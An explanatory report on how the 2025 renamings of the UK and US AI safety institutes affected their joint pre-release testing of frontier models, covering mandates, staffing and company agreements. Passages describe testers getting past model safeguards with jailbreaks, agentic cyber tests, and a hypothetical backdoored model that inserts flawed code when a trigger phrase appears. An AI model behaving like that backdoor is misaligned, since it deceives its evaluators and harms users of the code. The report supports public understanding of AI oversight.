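# How the 2025 renaming of the US and UK AI safety institutes affected their joint testing of AI models

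## What had the two institutes agreed to do together before 2025?

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) were government bodies that tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, for abilities that could cause serious harm. The two governments announced them in November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. On 1 April 2024 the governments signed a memorandum of understanding to work together, and by the end of that year the institutes had published two joint reports on models they had tested before release. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and in June 2025 the Trump administration turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Before these changes, the partners had agreed to less than some of the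 announcements at the time implied.

### Two testers without legal powers

The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government had announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. In the department's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its scope included both AI safety and AI security. The paper defined safety as understanding, preventing and reducing almost any kind of harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic. It defined security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and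 leaks.

The early agenda was correspondingly broad. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) listed four subjects for testing: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), societal impacts, autonomous systems, and the strength of developers' protections. The institute had about two dozen researchers at the time, and its staff had already done some work on bias. They had a language model give career advice to fictional teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. It mostly suggested that the teenager with less affluent parents become a historian.

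US AISI sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department that is best known for its work on measurement and standards. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a press release from the week in which President Biden signed an executive order on AI, already contained a plan to coordinate with the UK institute. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at a Washington think tank, the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described an organisation that combined testing, guidance and research. It could also call on cyber specialists from the defence and intelligence agencies and on other departments' knowledge of biological risks. (The body now has a third name, which is the title of its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing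 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

Neither institute could make a company hand over a model. Kelly told CSIS "we're not a regulatory organization", and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The British testers depended on access that leading companies had pledged to the taskforce in 2023 and that ministers hoped to carry over to the institute. The Americans relied on voluntary commitments and, from August 2024, on written agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced these in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, adding that US AISI would work closely with the UK institute on its feedback to the two companies. In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Haven (2024) considered it still an open question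 whether this kind of voluntary commitment would work. The two governments could therefore agree to test models together, but they also needed the developer's consent to test an unreleased one.

### What the tests involved

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still address any weaknesses before the public gets the model. The testers have to work quickly because they have the model only for a limited period. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described how they used that time in their technical report on one of Anthropic's models. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and the software environment, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed the results. They still expected ordinary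 users, with more time, to find ways of getting better performance out of the model than the testers had.

In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model replied with a proposed command, the software ran it in a sealed-off virtual computer, and the output went back to the model. This continued until the model solved the task or reached its step limit. A typical cyber task was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent had to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer.

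Other tests concerned safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse them or adding filters that block them. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In the joint work of 2024, it meant that machine-learning experts tried to write "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses the term more broadly, to include specialists who spend time with a model to find out what it can do, even if they don't have to get past any safeguards. Findings about safeguards and findings about ability answer different questions. A model may be able to give detailed information about pathogens but refuse to do so, and a model that refuses almost nothing may have little harmful information to give.

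A joint evaluation is a test whose results the two institutes publish under both names. In a parallel evaluation, each institute tests the same model separately and they produce no common report. The difference is in what they publish, since the two teams can do most of their testing apart even in a joint evaluation.

### The memorandum of April 2024

Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, signed the memorandum. It was to take effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Donelan reported it to Parliament on 16 April in a written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). She said the institutes were already working to align their scientific methods.

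Neither government appears to have published the full text of the memorandum. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short UK government note dated 2 April, "summarises key elements" of the agreement. The UK government lists no later update to the note. It does not cover how long the memorandum lasts, how either side may leave it, or what happens if one side does not do what it agreed to, though the full text may. The memorandum's status after the renamings is harder to establish, partly because the full text is not public.

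Nearly every item in the public wording is something the institutes "intend to" do. Governments often write this way when they want a political understanding without a legal obligation, though nobody without the full text can be certain that this was the case here. Outsiders could verify only one item, the intention to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a modest goal, because testing such a model does not require special access from its developer.

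The note is even weaker on staff exchanges, which the institutes agreed only to "explore". The US Department of Commerce promised "expert personnel exchanges" in the subheading of its press release, but further down it said only that the institutes would explore them. In its one-sentence summary, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the UK institute went further, saying that the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers" and that the institutes would "share model access".

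The government's note does not include shared access to models, which would have been a considerable commitment. The closest it comes is an intention to share information across all of the institutes' activities, in line with national law and contracts. The contracts matter because each institute made its own arrangements with the companies for access to unreleased models, so a company could in principle have set terms that kept its material from crossing the Atlantic.

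The note also contains nothing about which dangers the institutes should test for, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or bias. In the US Department of Commerce's press release, Raimondo spoke of "the full spectrum of risks", to national security and to society more broadly, but she was describing the partnership, not stating one of its terms. The two institutes could therefore drop or add a subject without departing from the published summary.

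In the remaining terms, the two governments agreed to build similar partnerships with other countries and to work with them on international standards for testing AI. Donelan told the UK Parliament that some of this work would happen in existing international forums, starting with the summit that the UK and South Korea would host in Seoul the following month.

### What followed in 2024

The institutes then published two joint pre-deployment reports. The first came out on 19 November 2024 and concerned an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Both institutes got past the safeguards they tested, the US institute in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks and the UK institute routinely with a mixture of public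 and private ones. The second report, on OpenAI's o1, came out on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the first three subjects but has no section on safeguards. The version of o1 that the institutes tested did not yet have all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In both cases the developer saw findings before release, the UK institute did not publish its biology results, and the institutes declined to judge whether the model was safe to release.

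MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the Sonnet exercise parallel testing. That is a fair description of the tests themselves, which US AISI and UK AISI each ran independently. But the institutes cooperated on method and on interpreting the results, and they published those results together, so the exercise still counts as a joint evaluation in the sense above.

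The cyber tests of Sonnet show how the institutes could benefit from working together. US AISI used 40 publicly available challenges, of which the new model solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 that it had developed itself and not published. On those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the new model solved 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model. A reader with only one institute's figures would not have seen that the new model was slightly behind in one set of tests and ahead in the other. This contrast should not carry much weight, though, because NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. For o1, US AISI also brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland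 Security, whose help the UK institute could hardly have arranged alone.

Strictly speaking, neither report met the memorandum's one countable target, because neither model was publicly accessible when the institutes tested it, though this testing was more demanding than what the target called for. A less well-known exercise fits the target's wording better. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They did this for a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and published the results as *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The network presented the exercise as a pilot for international testing and did not connect it to the memorandum.

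The pilot is also the best evidence of why the two governments wanted a shared method. All three teams gave the model the same school mathematics problems, and their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The staff compared code and output and traced the gap to how each team's software picked the answer out of the model's text and the length at which it cut the text off. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. Scores varied more on a reading-comprehension test, from 73.3 out of 100 for the UK to 82.7 for the US, but there the teams had deliberately written different prompts, and the US team had put more effort into its own. Since results for one model could differ this much on well-known public tests, two institutes working separately on secret tests would have had little chance of knowing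 whether different results came from the model or from their own software.

The UK government's summary of the memorandum contains seven commitments:

1. **Shared methods:** develop a common approach to evaluating models, including the infrastructure and procedures behind it.
2. **A joint test:** carry out one or more joint exercises on a model that is open to the public.
3. **Research:** work together on technical AI safety research.
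4. **Staff:** explore exchanges of personnel between the institutes.
5. **Information:** share information across all their activities, within the limits of national law and contracts.
6. **Other countries:** build similar partnerships with other governments.
7. **Standards:** work with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing and for the development and use of frontier models.

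## What did each government change when it renamed its institute?

The published terms of the 2024 memorandum let each government choose which dangers its institute tested for. Both governments made new choices in 2025, less than four months apart. British ministers said the new name better described work the institute was already doing. The US Commerce Secretary presented his change as a break with years of "censorship and regulations". The official texts support most of the British account. They also show more continuity on the American side than the Secretary's language suggests, though some tasks took the US institute well beyond testing for dangerous abilities.

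### The Paris summit

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. On 10 and 11 February, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

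About sixty countries, including France, India and China, signed the summit's closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the US and the UK refused. The British government said the declaration did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address national security. Vance's complaint was mainly about regulation, so the joint refusal is weak evidence of a joint policy. The British explanation does show that the government was already putting national security at the centre of its position on AI in the week of the renaming.

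Peter Kyle, the UK Technology Secretary, announced the new name three days after the Paris summit at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Vance spoke there the same day and accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech. The official texts contain no evidence that the renaming was a gesture to Washington, although the timing fits and the British press release contained a line about free speech. The government can also hardly have arranged a new research team with another ministry in the three days after the summit.

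### The British announcement of 14 February

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the renaming, said the institute would concentrate on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's list of test subjects had included chemical, biological and cyber misuse since February 2024, but not fraud or child sexual abuse.

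The meaning of "security" had changed since the institute's founding paper of 2023. Under that paper's definitions, an AI security institute would have had the much narrower job of protecting models from hackers. Kyle used the word to mean protecting the country and its citizens from people who misuse AI. Much of what the founding paper had called safety therefore stayed within the institute's remit as security, so the change of name is a poor guide to the change in the work.

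The UK institute's clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing, to research a range of crime and security issues. The UK government said, for example, that the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. This focus on domestic law enforcement differed from the questions about weapons and hacking that the institute had studied with the Americans in 2024.

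Ministers also named three defence and security partners. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, would help to assess the risks from frontier models. The other two were the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British research programme, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. Some of the cooperation announced in Munich probably already existed, though it is hard to tell how much. The press release described the partnership with the defence laboratory as a future one, but ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the House of Commons science committee that the institute and the laboratory "collaborate closely" on assessing dual-use scientific capabilities, meaning abilities with both civilian and military uses.

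#### What happened to bias and free speech

Ministers described the excluded subjects in slightly different ways. According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In his letter to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, Kyle also used "focus" but broadened the exclusion to "issues such as" these two. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) used the present tense, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

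The press release and the letter read as decisions about the institute's future work, whereas the written statement reads as a description of what it had been doing all along. None of them amounts to a ban on measuring bias, so the institute may still do so occasionally, for instance where a biased model would create a security problem.

The written statement describes the institute's past work mostly accurately, but the institute had done a little work on bias, including its test of a model's career advice. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its blog posts, contains no post from before the renaming with bias or free speech in the title or summary. Ministers were therefore ending a small line of work on bias and ruling out work on free speech, which the institute had not listed among its subjects.

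Kyle told Onwurah that his department was still dealing with bias in two other places. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports combined technical and social approaches to reducing bias and discrimination. The other was the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. In Kyle's account, neither involves the American partner, so moving bias there also removed it from the institutes' shared work.

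Ministers did not mention societal effects other than bias. The institute later published research on political persuasion, whether chatbots misinform voters, and productivity at work, so it evidently did not think the new remit barred it from studying such effects.

#### What the letter added

Kyle's letter says more than the press release about which models the institute would test. He wrote that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In the written statement, he said US companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously", but added that the UK needed to examine all models regardless of their origin. He named no other country, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very capable open-weight model the month before, and Kyle probably had this in mind.

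The press release was almost entirely about people misusing AI, but Kyle's letter also covered the possibility that AI systems might cause serious harm without any criminal or hostile state behind them. He cited the warning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come "from the models themselves". He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks and that the government must not ignore them. The letter and the written statement show that the institute had not given up its work on autonomous systems, although the press release alone might suggest that it had.

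Kyle justified the change partly by the test results, which he said showed a clear upward trend over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. He also thought the new name would match what the public expected of such a body. But the government mainly stressed continuity. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, who chaired it, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". The institute did change, in that it gained a new team and excluded a subject, but it added more than it lost. None of the texts withdrew a subject on which the two institutes had published joint results.

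The press release also announced an agreement between the UK and Anthropic on the use of AI in public services and scientific research. The agreement came from a separate Sovereign AI unit and is distinct from the institute's own arrangements for access to models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said only that the company would "continue to work closely" with the institute on research and evaluation.

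### Howard Lutnick's tasks for CAISI

The US Department of Commerce announced its change on 3 June 2025 in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The full headline called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

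This complaint is hard to match to anything US AISI had done. The institute had no regulatory powers, and Lutnick gave no example of censorship or of a standard that had limited a company. His remarks show how the administration wanted people to see the change, but the list of six tasks that followed is a better guide to what CAISI would do.

CAISI would work with other parts of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and would help industry develop voluntary standards. The Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's division for computing and cyber security, would take part. US AISI had also combined testing with guidance, but the focus changed. Lutnick's list concerns the security of AI systems, and the statement uses the word "safety" only in the old institute's name.

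**Agreements and evaluations.** This part of the statement is closest to the work US AISI had been doing with the British. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. The word "unclassified" suggests that CAISI would leave classified tests to other agencies, and a foreign partner can join unclassified work more easily. Unclassified work is not necessarily public, since a government can withhold a great deal without classifying it.

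In these evaluations CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but the natural reading is that the centre should look for dangers it can show in a test and spend less time on dangers that exist only in forecasts. A model's ability to break into a computer fits this description better than the possibility that a future model might escape human control, although testers can look for early signs of the latter. The effect on the centre's work depends largely on how strictly it applies the word, because evaluators often cannot know whether they can demonstrate a risk until they have tried. The phrase "such as" also leaves room for other subjects. Both joint reports in 2024 covered cyber and biology, and both had a section on software and AI development, which is not among Lutnick's examples.

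CAISI would assess the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international AI competition. These assessments differ from testing whether a model is dangerous, since a harmless model that writes excellent software matters greatly in judging which country is ahead but hardly at all in a test for weapons knowledge. The British announcement contained no comparable task. Kyle wanted the UK institute to test models from every country, but he gave security as the reason and did not ask it to assess which country was ahead.

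**Adversaries' systems.** Lutnick also wanted the centre to look for weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" that might arise from using adversaries' AI. He did not say which countries counted as adversaries. He mentioned backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular input triggers them. For example, a foreign model might write sound code in every ordinary test but insert a flaw when it meets a certain phrase. This task did not cover backdoors in American models, though elsewhere in the statement the department promised to identify threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

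Testing a model for foreign influence is close to the work on bias that the British institute was no longer to focus on. To find out whether a model promotes a foreign government's views, testers have to examine how it answers political questions and decide which answers are slanted. Kyle was writing about discrimination and free speech, and Lutnick about hostile states, but a joint test of political slant would still have been an awkward fit for the British remit.

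The centre would develop and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The o1 tests had also involved other federal agencies, including a health agency. Lutnick named no health agency as a partner, but his list was not exhaustive, so the omission may mean little.

**Foreign regulation and international standards.** CAISI would represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It would also work with the Information Technology Laboratory to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This was the largest departure from the earlier arrangement and the change most directly relevant to the British partnership. Under the 2024 memorandum, the two governments intended to work with others on international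 standards for safety testing. Governments often pursue dominance within a cooperative process, but the two aims conflict when partners disagree about what the standard should be.

It also put CAISI in an unusual position towards the UK. The British institute is not a regulator, but the British government makes laws that apply to American technology companies. CAISI could therefore test a model with the institute while opposing the plans of another part of the government. Lutnick did not end the cooperation, but his statement does not list it among the centre's tasks or mention the UK, allied institutes or the international network to which both bodies belonged.

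The centre remained inside NIST and would also work with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A week later, NIST's acting director presented the change to the agency's advisory committee. His slide, in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), listed the new name, the role as industry's main contact and the continued home within NIST, but not the foreign tasks.

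### The two mandates compared

The table sets Kyle's press release, letter and written statement beside Lutnick's list.

| | UK institute, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; also risks from the models themselves | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber, biosecurity and chemical weapons; also backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
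| Subjects left out | Bias and free speech, by name | None by name, but no mention of bias, social effects or loss of control |
| Role in standards | None mentioned; the institute provides evidence for policymakers | Guidelines, voluntary standards, and US "dominance" of international standards |
| Foreign task | Test models from any country; share research with allies | Assess adversaries' systems and international competition; resist "burdensome" foreign regulation |
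| Relation to industry | Tests in partnership with leading developers | Industry's main contact in the US government; voluntary agreements |

Both governments list chemical, biological and cyber risks, so the two institutes could test a model together on these subjects without stretching either mandate. Other subjects are harder to share. The American list has no equivalent to the British work on fraud and child abuse, and the British texts have no equivalent to the American interest in competition. Risks from the models themselves are an intermediate case, because Kyle included them and Lutnick neither included nor excluded them.

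Kyle told Parliament that the institute's research would "be shared with our allies", and he presented testing as a contribution to common security. The international tasks that Lutnick listed all concerned American interests. His list came from a short press statement, and governments often cooperate on things that such statements leave out. Still, an American official who wanted to justify a joint test with the British would have found little in the list to cite, apart from the general tasks of evaluating models and coordinating methods.

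The difference over standards later narrowed. By October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was proposing, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It said it did not want to impose requirements.

Both institutes still depended on companies' consent. Lutnick described the agreements as voluntary, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the British institute as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers more than a year and a half after its renaming. CAISI formally became industry's "primary point of contact" in Washington, which may have made it more useful to companies. The role could also make the centre more reluctant to publish findings that companies would dislike, though Lutnick's statement did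 not require it to withhold them.

### A real break or a new label?

Critics of the changes included the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Paulo Carvao, a Harvard fellow who writes on technology policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, saw the American change more favourably. Its response, published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited this to support from both parties, industry and the public.

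If the institute's core mission is testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, there is a strong case that the mission survived the renaming. Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements, the evaluations, the guidance and the links with security agencies, and he left the institute where it was within the government. The administration could have closed it in June 2025, since it had already revoked Biden's order on AI and its vice-president had gone to Paris to play down AI safety. A group that wanted the government to keep testing models therefore had reason to welcome the outcome, even with the new name.

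But the favourable reading holds only if you ignore half of the list. Assessing international competition, examining adversaries' systems for hidden influence and resisting foreign regulation are hard to describe as the old mission under a new name. They serve a government that wants its own industry to win. The centre can still test carefully, and the people who test American models for cyber abilities can use much the same methods on Chinese ones. But the government's aim gives the centre an interest in the results, so it has to work harder to persuade outsiders that a foreign model deserved a poor score.

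Critics can also point out that Lutnick's list omits the wider risks to society that his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had included when she announced the partnership. Social harms such as discrimination affect large numbers of people now, and there is good evidence for many of them, so they seem to qualify as "demonstrable". Their absence suggests that the focus on national security limited Lutnick's list more than the word "demonstrable" did. However, neither of the two institutes' joint reports in 2024 had a section on bias or social effects, so the renamings narrowed what the partners might have tested together in future more than what they had been testing.

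The critical reading needs more qualification for the UK. Ministers did explicitly drop bias, and closer ties with defence bodies may make the institute less open, since defence and intelligence work tends to be secret. But Kyle kept the risks from autonomous systems in scope, moved bias to other programmes within his department and promised to share research with allies. He also said repeatedly that the institute had always worked on security, and the topics it tested in 2024 largely confirm this. The British renaming looks like a modest change of remit with a good deal of political presentation. The American renaming was a larger change because it added national aims to a technical body, although it left the technical work in place.

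### The American body's third name

CAISI kept its name for about sixteen months. In a post of 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute gave CAISI's new name, the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", as an example of the technical authorities it had worked with. NIST now uses this name, abbreviated to CAISSI, on the centre's official page. The page has no note that the centre was formerly CAISI, but it contains Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Below them, a news item about Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, still has CAISI as the assessor. Both names also appear in NIST's news list, which includes a draft guide from CAISSI on measuring how much AI helps people to carry out a task and, further down, earlier evaluations by CAISI, including one with the British institute.

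The probable cause is The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal departments must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other official material, as far as the law permits, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a page that for years introduced the agency's work on AI, had its new title by 30 September, the day after the order.

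No official notice appears to give a date or reason for CAISI becoming CAISSI. The change almost certainly came between 29 September, when Trump signed the order, and 12 October, when the British used the new name. Whoever chose the new title presumably meant to add only one letter to the abbreviation, since simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

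Trump presented the new term as more accurate, saying in early December, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Politico read the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid growing calls to restrain its development, according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The new term is confusing because AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A reader unfamiliar with the order might therefore think that CAISSI tested only such systems. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, and so includes spam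 filters.

The order did not change which technologies federal law covers, and Wiley notes that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until amended. It requires Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to propose a new legal definition of SI. Six days before Trump signed the order, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that might hold back innovation. That is close to the position Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025.

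The centre's tasks hardly changed with this renaming. Apart from the new terminology, the main difference between Lutnick's list and the current page is that the Information Technology Laboratory no longer appears in the two passages on standards, where the centre's partners are now simply "NIST staff". That edit may be unrelated to the order. The page still includes the focus on demonstrable risks, the assessment of adversaries' systems and the opposition to burdensome foreign regulation.

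## Did the staff, budgets and company agreements survive?

After the renamings, both bodies still had mandates that allowed them to test models together, but they also needed staff to run the tests, money to pay them, and developers willing to hand over unreleased models. The company agreements fared best. The American body had agreements with more developers in 2026 than in 2024, and the UK institute had added several partnerships. The American body's leadership fared worst. Budgets are the hardest to judge because the available figures are mostly starting sums and proposals.

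### The heads of the American body

Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's first director, left on 5 February 2025, nine days before the British renaming and four months before the American one. Insurance Journal (2025) credited her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and with its work with similar bodies abroad. Her departure therefore probably deprived the British of their best-established contact in Washington.

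Press reports do not make clear who ran the body for the next fourteen months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him almost at once. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and quotes an official who said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* instead describes Burns as a director whom the administration pushed out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The official did not give that reason, but it is plausible, since the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February after the company refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

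The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026, and one of its officials said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the statement Mitchell quoted in April, the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and had not mentioned a short term. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head of CAISI while remaining director of NIST, his main job, which he had started three weeks earlier.

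The department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The AP also reported that the centre, which it called "tiny", had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same story, added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In June, some officials had already thought a new executive order was assigning CAISI's work to another group. Gizmodo, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, wrote at the time that CAISI would probably keep testing models but might no longer be able to share its findings with the public.

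These gaps matter for the British partnership because the public summary of the 2024 memorandum consists almost entirely of intentions. Someone senior on each side has to keep carrying them out, and an acting head who also runs all of NIST has limited time for that. The halt in publication may matter more, because a joint evaluation needs a result that both institutes publish. The halt could leave them with no joint results to publish even if the American institute kept all its testers and company agreements.

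The technical work evidently did not depend on having a permanent director. By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Fall had been director for only about two weeks, so he could have overseen very few of them.

### The heads of the UK institute

The UK institute changed directors twice after its renaming, with no reported gap either time. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, stayed until about September 2025, then became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for the institute. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that his successor was Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

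Transformer wrote that Adam Beaumont's appointment seemed to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. It may also have helped relations with the Americans, because Beaumont had advised on security and defence policy in Washington as well as in London, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over as director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). According to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, de Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up the institute. He was therefore advising the Prime Minister when the two governments signed the 2024 memorandum. Although he had served a Conservative government, the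 Labour government brought him back in March 2026 as a part-time civil service adviser on AI and investment, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026).

Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, was head of safety at the taskforce from which the institute grew in 2023 and then held several senior posts at the institute, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. In the last of these, as deputy director of the research unit, he set the research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. UKTN nevertheless presented him as another outsider who would "join" the institute after a decade in various government departments. His appointment is the best evidence that the people who knew how the institute tested models in 2024 still had influence there in 2026.

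Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in August 2025, as Transformer and BusinessCloud reported. She kept her post at the institute, which lost some of her time but presumably gained direct access to the Prime Minister's office.

Turnover was higher among the politicians. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as Technology Secretary in September 2025, seven months after Kyle announced the new name, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute. By August 2026 the government had abolished the technology department and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates other departments' work. The British and American testers both moved closer to their heads of government in the same year, though in Britain this was a formal transfer of responsibility.

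### Layoffs and hiring

On 19 February, two weeks after Kelly left, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected the administration to fire them imminently, and that this would gut US AISI. Probationary employees are mostly new to their federal jobs and have weaker protection against dismissal. US AISI was barely a year old, so firing them threatened it far more than NIST's older laboratories. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that roughly 500 people across NIST could lose their jobs. Some staff had already received verbal notice, but the administration had not finally decided how many to fire. A day later, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for anyway".

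NIST fired 73 probationary employees on 3 March, about 15% of the number that Bloomberg Government had reported. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handled subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Up to 31 people in other parts of NIST lost their jobs, and some of them may have done policy or administrative work for US AISI. The March cuts therefore spared the institute's testers, but some may still have left, because the figures exclude resignations, which are common when people expect to be fired.

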